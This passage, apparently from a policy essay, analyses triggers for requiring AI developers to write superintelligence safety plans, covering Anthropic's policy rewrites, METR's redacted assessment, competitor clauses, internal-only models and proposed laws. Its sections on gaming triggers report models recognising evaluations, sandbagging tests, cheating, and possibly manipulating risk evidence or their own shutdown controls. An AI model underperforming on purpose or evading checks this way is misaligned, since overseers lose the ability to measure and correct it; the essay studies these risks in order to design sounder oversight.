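Establishing the cause of the acceleration was harder than estimating its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much was due to AI.

METR ruled out one rival explanation with confidence: that training compute had started growing faster. This was relatively easy because someone with the company's records would notice the growth required. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, compute would have to grow 27-fold in a year instead of threefold to explain the whole increase.

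Outsiders don't have those records, but they can see Anthropic's spending. Rijo reports that the company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. That figure isn't enough to tell whether spending explains the acceleration, because a company also uses compute to serve customers and can speed up research by moving chips from customers to experiments without buying any. METR had data on training compute in each area of the company's work, and an auditor would need at least that much to judge the cause.

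Hiring could also explain the acceleration. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try many more. In Cotra's model, a larger team is not equivalent to the same team working ten times as fast, and she thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this acceleration by hiring any number of people. Her argument depends on the estimate that progress has doubled, and it does not rule out better ideas or a one-off gain from a new training method.

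Whether a trigger fires could depend on how it treats the cause of faster progress. If progress is exactly twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the baseline. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so the full doubling counts. A stricter law that counted only AI's contribution toward the same threshold would not be triggered. Anthropic's version is easier to apply and makes more sense for planning, since a company progressing at double speed has less time to prepare, whatever the reason.

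### The evidence outsiders cannot see

METR kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included forecasts for future models, the analysis of possible bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for thinking that AI was behind the continuing acceleration. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether they mattered to its findings.

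Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is fair, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help others do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic commercially, and an outsider cannot tell Anthropic's motive for a given redaction.

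Readers can examine the size of the acceleration because METR published its analysis of the index. But they have to take METR's word on the cause, and on whether any obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration in the next year. The bottleneck question bears on the policy's requirement that the doubling seem likely to lead to more.

However, publishing all the evidence would not have produced agreement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. No second evaluator has tried to make an estimate with the same access, and one might have reached a different number.

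A drafter can make the trigger less dependent on secret evidence by basing it on information that is safe to publish. A company could report each internal model's score on a public index and the date when most of its staff began using the model, without revealing how it was trained. Other researchers could then recalculate the pace of progress using their own baselines. Evidence about the cause of any speedup would still need a confidential audit, which is another reason to make the trigger depend on it as little as possible.

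## Preventing developers and models from gaming the trigger

Some ways of avoiding a trigger only work against one kind of measure. A developer can distil a large model or split a training run to stay under a compute threshold, and whoever chooses the test tasks can shorten a model's measured time horizon. Almost any trigger can be avoided if the developer rewrites the threshold, cites a less careful rival as justification, tests its models half-heartedly, or keeps its strongest model for its own staff. A model may also do badly on tests on purpose. Companies have had defensible reasons for much of what follows, so the rules should not depend on proving bad faith.

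### Rewriting the threshold as it approaches

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the easiest to trace, because the company publishes a log of its changes. It has redefined the threshold three times in 2026.

| Version | In force from | What counts as crossing | Anthropic's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Lower level: fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Upper level: dramatically accelerates effective scaling | To separate two levels of ability |
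| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite, because one developer cannot keep overall risk low alone |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress is double the pace expected without much AI help | Readers found the old wording ambiguous |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained earlier pace, and further acceleration must seem likely | To exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown |

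The most important change came in February, when version 3.0 dropped the lower level. Under version 2.1, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" if a model reached that level, explaining the most immediate risks from models with goals of their own and how it had dealt with them. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

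In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had already been using the new definition for the upper level. The company no longer commits to an affirmative case, instead recommending that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety at that point.

If an unclear result counts as a crossing, the old, lower threshold would have triggered planning on 10 February, nine months before Anthropic declared the newer one met. A company that began the lighter plan that day would finish it around 22 December.

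A real ambiguity led to version 3.1. Anthropic said that readers could take two years of progress in one year to mean either doubled progress or doubled researcher productivity. Productivity doubles well before progress does, so Anthropic would have met the productivity reading much earlier. Anthropic chose doubled progress, which takes longer to meet but is also the more natural reading. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) calls the changes "mostly clarificatory" but says that some were substantive.

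Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year on some index, would now gain only five without AI, and still gains 10 with it. AI doubles the company's current pace, which is enough under version 3.1, but version 3.4 requires 20 points. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady pace may just continue. That is a fair reason for a rule about runaway progress, but a planning trigger should still count the company in this example, because it depends on AI for half its progress.

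The new wording took effect a week before 15 July, and METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by that date. I know of no evidence that Anthropic timed the change to avoid a crossing, and it declared the threshold met in November under the stricter wording. But the same definition also determines which models count as "highly capable". That status can make outside review compulsory, and Anthropic's promises about competitors also depend on it, so changing the definition changes several duties at once.

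Williams and Freund disliked the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy at first but became more positive on closer reading. The old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep. Mowshowitz (2026) is less forgiving in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He expects any leading company to modify a threshold that its model has technically crossed if the crossing looks harmless. He also expects the company to act carefully when a model is obviously risky but below the threshold. He thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a crossing shouldn't count, but accepts that some loosening must be possible, because otherwise nobody would dare write a strict rule.

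The warning sign is a company changing a definition soon after it starts having trouble ruling out that its models meet the old one. A good remedy is to let the new definition take effect immediately but keep the old one in force for a year, so that a model meeting either one makes the plan mandatory. The company can then correct a mistake without escaping the duty. It should also say which of its current models would meet each definition, because that shows whether the change makes the trigger stricter or looser. Anthropic's policy requires the company to log every change, but lets it publish a new version on the day that version takes effect.

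### Clauses about competitors

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, but it makes that assessment itself. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. This last requirement should limit a race to the bottom, because two companies that both followed such a rule strictly could not take turns undercutting each other.

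Anthropic's version has become broader over time. According to Williams and Freund, the original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before the third version, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals lacked them. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

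The current appendix on competitors commits Anthropic to delaying development, if necessary, in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Neither covers a close race in which one rival is careless. That gap matters now because Epoch AI rates the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI about equal. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to.

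Anthropic's defence is that acting alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought it was binding. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but think that by its own logic, Anthropic must push harder for regulation.

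This defence is much weaker against a duty to plan, because writing a plan places little burden on a company and a careless rival makes the plan more useful. It is stronger against the burdensome parts of carrying the plan out, especially any promise to stop. The duty to write a plan should therefore have no competitor clause, and the company should state in the plan what it will do if a rival pushes ahead.

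If the drafter allows relief from the expensive parts, the company should have to name the rival and supply its evidence, and the relief should expire after perhaps 90 days unless the company shows that the rival is still a problem. A company that invokes the clause just as its own model reaches a threshold, or that cannot name a rival, is probably abusing it.

### Weak elicitation

A company can underestimate its model's capabilities without intending to. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

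These techniques can matter a lot, though. If a model solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts and testers can recognise a correct answer, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Whether a trigger set at a 50% success rate fires would therefore depend on how many attempts the testers allowed.

In the same month, Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. It also replaced some specific testing rules, including one about using 1% of compute for elicitation, with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential attackers. Anthropic argues that specific methods go out of date as research advances. That is true, but two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company has tried as hard as an attacker would.

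A drafter can avoid this by specifying who tests and what counts, and leaving the methods open. Outside testers would get a fixed budget and a version of the model without refusals, and the highest valid score anyone obtained would count. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers are a good starting point. Reviewers need relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company, and reasons to be candid, which rules out groups that depend entirely on AI developers for revenue.

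A developer's elicitation was probably weak if outsiders get much higher scores than the developer did. SecureBio's virology score for GPT-6 Astra was close to OpenAI's, which is some evidence that OpenAI had tried properly on that test.

Testers also need reliable information about the model they are given. METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A law could require such answers and penalise false ones.

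### Strong models that stay inside the company

A rule that takes effect only when a model is released does not cover models that a developer keeps for itself. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff were using this "Model 2" heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic intended it for internal use only.

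Mowshowitz also gives the scores on Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 (internal only) | 62.8% |

A trigger set at 60% on this test would have caught Model 2, unless it applied only to released models. A general index would barely have shown the difference, because Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic left out general skills that the model didn't need for its purpose.

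Developers may have good reasons not to release such a model. It may be too specialised to sell or too dangerous to give to the public, and Mowshowitz adds that releasing it might speed up competitors. But keeping it inside the company does not reduce the risk from automated AI research, because that research happens inside the company.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy covers any internal model that the company judges to pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, this includes models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish a discussion of a covered model within 30 days of deciding that it qualifies. Williams and Freund wrote in March that no other frontier company reported on internal models in such a structured way. The weakness is that Anthropic itself decides which models qualify. A model that does most of the research under human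 direction is not fully autonomous, so it falls outside the guaranteed minimum.

Outsiders can review how developers use AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that these evaluators monitor how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute.

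An auditor should be suspicious if researchers rely on a model that no test report mentions, or if a company starts using much more compute to run models for its own staff without announcing a new one. The trigger should apply from the first time anyone uses a model for research. Waiting until most employees have access would be too late, because a small research team can use the model to speed up progress before then.

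### Models that recognise tests or underperform

Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, is now very common in at least some tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

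That does not show that the model behaved differently as a result. How often the model suspects a test during ordinary work also matters. If that rate is also 96%, its suspicion is useless for distinguishing tests from ordinary work. If the rate were 10%, a model that acted on its suspicions could behave well in nearly every test and differently in nine out of ten real jobs.

The 96% figure comes from an alignment evaluation, which measures how a model chooses to behave. Awareness of being tested is less of a problem in a capability test, because a model can recognize the test and still perform as well as it can. It becomes a problem if the model also has a reason to score badly. A published trigger could provide one, since models learn from public text and could infer that a high score would restrict them or their developer. This is speculative, and a duty to write a plan gives a model less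 reason to hide its ability than a duty to halt does.

The evidence on sandbagging is less alarming but also weaker. In 2025, METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not deliberately underperforming, although the review found many cases of cheating. This method will become less reliable as models solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning.

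In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but said that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. Mowshowitz thinks the judgement is probably right for now, but notes that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. He expects developers to catch deliberate sandbagging over time. He is less confident that they would catch a model that underperforms because it lacks motivation. He thinks such underperformance already happens to some extent, though probably not enough to be a serious problem on its own.

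Even moderate sandbagging could delay a trigger by months. Suppose a model deliberately fails a fifth of the tasks it could do. To show 50% success, it must really be capable of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. With the earlier slope of β = 0.6, the measured horizon falls by

log(0.625 / 0.375) / 0.6 ≈ 0.85 doublings

At 3.6 months per doubling, that hides about three months of progress. A model could hide more progress by failing fewer tasks if it failed only those near the threshold.

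Several signs can reveal that test scores understate a model's ability. The model may fail easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, or successive models may all score just below the threshold. Staff may trust a model with work that seems too hard for it given its test scores. Testers can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks, because a large improvement after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability. If a developer cannot explain such a result, the test should be treated as unclear, and therefore as crossing the threshold.

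Checking test scores against real work helps only if somebody reads the records. Mowshowitz points out that models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the company didn't notice until it did a large retrospective review.

### Which triggers depend on the model's cooperation

| Trigger | Does the model have to try its best? | What a model could still distort |
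|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | The records, if AI compiles them |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes | The score |
| Time horizon | Yes | The score, especially on long tasks |
| Company-wide pace of progress | Mostly no | Benchmark scores used to measure the pace |
| AI's share of research work | No | The records, if AI compiles them |

Company-wide pace is fairly robust to models hiding ability because it depends on the differences between their scores. If every model hid three points on an index, the measured pace would stay the same. It would fall only if later models hid more than earlier ones. In the earlier example, progress rose from 10 points a year to 19. If models hid nothing at the start of the second year and three points by the end, the measured acceleration would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

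Records are harder to game than test scores, but developers increasingly use AI to analyse those records. Anthropic plans to have AI search the logs of all its critical development work for security threats and worrying behaviour. It also warns that once AI can automate research, AI may produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Reviewers should then, it says, consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. An auditor should therefore have at least one figure that people can check without AI, such as chip-hours from the data centre's own meters. Such a figure is particularly useful when the company has redacted the rest of its evidence.

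### A checklist for drafters

- Freeze the definition, the baseline and the edition of each test when the trigger takes effect. If anyone changes them, keep the old version in force beside the new one for 12 months.
- Require the company to publish its reasons for any change, together with a list of the models that would cross under each version.
- Count internal use, starting from the first time anyone uses a model for research, even if the company never intends to release it.
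- Require outside elicitation on a version of the model without refusals, at the developer's expense, and count the highest valid score.
- Treat an unexplained low score as unclear, and an unclear result as a crossing.
- Leave competitor clauses out of the duty to write the plan. Where they apply to carrying it out, require a named rival, evidence and an expiry date.
- Ask for at least one record that people can verify without relying on the developer's AI.

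## Deciding who declares a crossing and what must follow

A trigger has no effect until somebody declares that a developer has crossed it. Anthropic declared its own crossing, based the declaration on a forecast, and was required to do very little afterwards. A drafter can choose differently on each point.

### The developer, an evaluator or a regulator

Developers have made the important declarations so far. Under Anthropic's policy, just two people, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, must approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway.

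This arrangement is quick, and nobody has better evidence than the company, but the company also has the most to lose from a declaration. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September, mostly leaves the developers in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, some of the audits are external, and the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

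Outside checks have been weakest on self-improvement, the area where they matter most for superintelligence. The proposal to halt development at a two-month time horizon included the complaint that GPT-5.5 had no outside evaluator for self-improvement, which probably still applies in part. SecureBio, Irregular and the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on biology or hacking. METR's time horizon for the model is relevant to self-improvement, but METR published it after OpenAI had rated both Astra and its successor in that category.

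Anthropic has gone further by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had employee-like access and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators, and Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. I agree, because two evaluators with full access could still reach different verdicts if each used its own methods.

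Anthropic decides whether to declare a crossing. These evaluators only report what they find, and Anthropic can require some redactions. Its policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic's leaders and trustees decide whether these conditions hold, although the trust can also ask for a review at any time. Under the policy, reviewers should comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR published its review of the August report 83 days after Anthropic published the report.

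An outside evaluator can be reluctant to offend a company even if the company doesn't pay it. METR took no money for its October assessment, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to do the next one. A large consultancy easily passes a test based on how much of its revenue comes from AI developers, but it may want other business from them. Anthropic's rules against equity and close personal ties don't address either problem. A regulator could help by choosing the evaluator itself and charging the developer for the work.

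Anthropic agrees that developers should not make the final decision indefinitely. According to its policy, it would probably be best for third parties to govern all frontier developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. A regulator can demand evidence and apply the same definition to every company, but it would still have to make hard judgements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks disputes over whether to block a model are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but would still rather have the government decide than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

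I would let the developer, an embedded evaluator or the regulator trigger a duty to write a plan. The developer would have to declare a crossing as soon as it believed one had occurred. The evaluator could report a crossing to the regulator without the developer's permission, and the regulator could also act on its own evidence. Only the regulator could cancel the duty.

This would produce more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly declared a crossing in 5% of years, independently of the others, a company would face a false alarm in about 14% of years. That rate is acceptable for a duty to plan but much too high for a halt, which should require a decision by the regulator.

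### Observed or expected crossings

Anthropic's threshold is met if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, and its November declaration relied on an expected doubling. Counting expectations can greatly change the warning time. In the earlier example where the pace of progress doubles every six months, a company that waits to observe a doubled pace has 2.6 months of usable warning.

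Suppose the company instead declares a crossing when it expects the pace to double in six months. Danger is then 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 months away. There is no detection lag, so subtracting 1.2 months for the declaration leaves 12.3 months, more than the 10.4 months the lighter plan needs. None of the thresholds based on observed acceleration left enough time for that plan.

The gain depends on what "expect" means, and Anthropic's policy sets no time limit or probability. A company that thinks its progress will double in 2030 could be said to expect a doubling already, while one that sees a 40% chance of a doubling by next summer could say that it doesn't expect one. A planning trigger might fire when the company puts the chance of a crossing within six months at 20% or more. Even if the company's probabilities were accurate, up to four in five of the times it fired would not be followed by a crossing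 within six months, though in some of those cases the crossing would come later.

A company could avoid such a clause by never making a forecast, so the law should require one every quarter and let the embedded evaluator make its own from the same data. The regulator would need to see those forecasts even if the public could not.

Compute laws already cover expected crossings. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the compute threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. California's law covers a company that intends to use enough compute to cross its threshold. These crossings are much easier to forecast than ones that depend on the pace of progress, because developers plan their training runs.

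### What Anthropic owed after its declaration

In the filing that declared the crossing, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow, as Zinner notes. Its policy is more specific, listing what Anthropic plans to do at the automated research threshold and what it recommends that the whole industry do.

| | Anthropic's plan for itself | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
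|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers; internal testers who find more ways round the safeguards than outside bounty hunters do | A strong argument that even teams backed by leading states would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the models |
| Insiders | Records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats from staff and from AI systems | A strong argument that the models would not significantly help any insider, including the chief executive, to cause a catastrophe |
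| The models themselves | Regular alignment assessments, including attempts to look inside the models | A strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |
| Reporting | Risk reports on all this work, with review by at least one outside party | – |

The right-hand column is much more demanding. A company could do everything in the left-hand column and still have no convincing argument that its models are safe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

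Even the left-hand column contains little that the crossing made compulsory. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the column summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and adds no separate plans. Many of those are goals from its safety roadmap, which Anthropic describes in the policy as "not hard commitments" and can change. It was already pursuing them before November and would have continued without declaring a crossing.

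Outside review is the main duty that depends on the threshold, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's declaration triggered it. The policy requires review only for a report on a model that has crossed the threshold, but the declaration was about the company. On a literal reading, Anthropic has crossed the threshold but none of its models has. A drafter can avoid this problem by applying the duty to the company from the date of the declaration.

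The next deadline is for a risk report, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months. The last came out on 14 August, so the next is due by 14 February 2027, 96 days after the declaration. Anthropic has to discuss in the report whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching recommendations for the industry. It must also outline how it will keep monitoring and reducing the risks. Anthropic could expand that outline into a superintelligence safety plan, but the policy does not require this.

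### The pause of 30 November

Twenty days after the declaration, Amodei announced a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. News reports describe it differently. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the long first stage of training, for the company's next frontier model. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) says the start moved from November to January.

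Anthropic is also reassigning more than 100 engineers to safety work. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

None of the stated reasons connect these actions to the threshold. Amodei presents the company's actions as voluntary and as a way to show that it believes in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. CNN and Deutscher both report that the aim was to let safety measures catch up. The policy requires a delay only in the situations involving competitors described earlier. The timing suggests that whatever led to the declaration may also have influenced the pause, but a drafter cannot count the pause as a consequence of the trigger.

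The slowdown is small. Lifland reports modelling by the AI Futures Project in which the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

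Häggström (2026) reaches a similar view with simpler reasoning in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous point. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, less time than it takes to write the lighter plan, let alone carry it out. A pause in public releases does even less because it does not limit internal use.

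The steps still go further than Anthropic had led people to expect. In June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company wanted a global mechanism to slow or pause development, with the leading labs taking part and a credible way to check that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would embed evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic took a small step alone, and according to Deutscher, OpenAI has done something similar with its next flagship model.

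### The Future of Life Institute's criticism

The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicises an open statement calling for curbs on Anthropic's political influence. Signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and several Nobel laureates. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while telling investors that it is a competitive advantage. Anthony Aguirre, its president, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and push for a law that makes competitors stop too.

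The institute also says that Anthropic removed key tripwires for self-improvement from its policy this year. That is a fair description of the February rewrite, which dropped the lower research threshold. Aguirre's claim that most experts expect humans to lose control if AI improves itself is harder to assess, because the statement cites no survey.

Anthropic declared the crossing in an amended prospectus, where few people would look. Eight days later, the institute was still quoting the earlier warning that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold. The institute, a well-staffed critic writing about this subject, had either missed the declaration or chosen not to use it. A planning trigger should require the company to publish a dated notice that identifies the threshold and describes what the company will now do.

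### Has Anthropic produced a superintelligence safety plan?

The roadmap sets goals for the next year or so. The policy sets out what a good safety argument would have to establish but doesn't make the argument. The framework on the pace of AI development, due in January, will offer options to governments rather than describe Anthropic's own conduct.

Amodei's essay includes a promise to stop, which a plan would need. He believes AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise depends on the company's own belief and does not specify what evidence would change it. A plan would have to specify which test results or failures would make Anthropic stop, and who inside the company could order it.

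If Anthropic had started on the day of the declaration, it would finish the lighter plan around 22 September 2027 and the demanding plan in late May 2028.

### What existing laws require

The laws in force mostly leave the developer to notice that it has crossed a line.

| | Who decides | What the developer owes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer notifies the European Commission, which can also designate a model itself | Testing of the model, including adversarial testing; assessment and reduction of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents; cybersecurity | Notice within two weeks; incident reports without undue delay |
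| California's SB 53 | The developer | A published safety framework, if its revenue is high enough; a transparency report for each new frontier model; incident reports; summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Framework reviewed every year; transparency report by the time of release; incidents within 15 days; summaries every three months by default |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | Much the same as in California | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours |

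None of the three requires a plan for superintelligence. California's law comes closest because it requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. A superintelligence safety plan would cover this among other things, but the law lets a company limit its description to current models and doesn't require it to say when it would stop.

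The EU's AI Act also covers models that exist or are on the way. Providers must assess and reduce each model's systemic risks. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice must consider loss of control as one of those risks. Neither the act nor the code calls for an account of how a company would handle much more capable systems later.

The simplest legal change might be to add a superintelligence section to the framework that California already requires. Large developers already have to publish this framework and review it every year, so the extra work would be in the planning, and the state would not need to create a new filing. However, the law doesn't assign anyone to judge whether a framework is good enough, so an inadequate plan would still comply.

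### Bills in Congress and Amodei's principles

The proposals for federal law go further, mainly by letting the government block dangerous models. Transformer's December survey covers three that would do this: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

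Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is stricter. *"Civilizational extinction risk"* (Stan, 2026) relays CNBC's account of a summary Khanna shared in September, before he introduced the bill. Lifland quotes Amodei's principles at length.

| Proposal | What sets it off | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A model that the government considers dangerous | The government, through the new regulator | The government can block the model, but the bill sets no binding safety standards |
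| MONITOR Act | A developer's wish to release an advanced model | The same | The developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Capability growth that the government considers too fast, among other things | The same, with government evaluators inside companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Human Control Over AI Act | A model that recursively improves itself, or that changes its own core goals, containment or shutdown controls | A new federal agency, with independent auditors inside every frontier lab | A ban until federal safeguards exist and the agency approves |
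| Amodei's principles | The start of training or internal use of a new frontier model | Government agencies, with licensed testers and embedded evaluators | A risk assessment and testing; a waiting period before the model helps to improve its successors; possibly a block |

The proposals' requirements would apply at very different times. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but by then a company could have been using the model for research for months. Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would not take effect for a year and a half. Khanna's ban has no set end date because that depends on when the government writes the safeguards. Amodei's assessments would come earliest because they start with training.

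Khanna's trigger is also the hardest to apply. A ban on models that recursively improve themselves requires a line between self-improvement and ordinary development, and nobody has agreed on one yet. The other half of the trigger is clearer, because an auditor with the logs could usually tell whether a model had changed its own shutdown controls. The bill would back this up with criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or logging. It would also require the agency to license training and deployment, so the agency could act before anyone has settled the definition of self-improvement.

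The new agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Naming companies avoids arguments over thresholds, but the list would need regular updates to add new developers and existing ones that catch up.

Amodei's trigger is attractive for a planning duty because a developer knows when it has started to train a new frontier model, and an embedded evaluator can check. What counts as a new model is uncertain, since developers keep training the models they already have. A company might describe a large advance as an update to avoid another assessment. A rule could count a model as new if further training adds more than a set amount of compute or raises a benchmark score by a set number of points.

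Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, but not the plan to block models at capability thresholds unless safety has kept up. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute companies use for AI research. Lifland also thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. If that is right, no single developer's plan could be enough, though a developer would still need one to know what to do while governments negotiated.

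Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and as saying that compliance should not shield a company from liability. Under such a law, a state could require a superintelligence plan even if Congress did not, and a company could not defend itself in court merely by showing that it had filed one.

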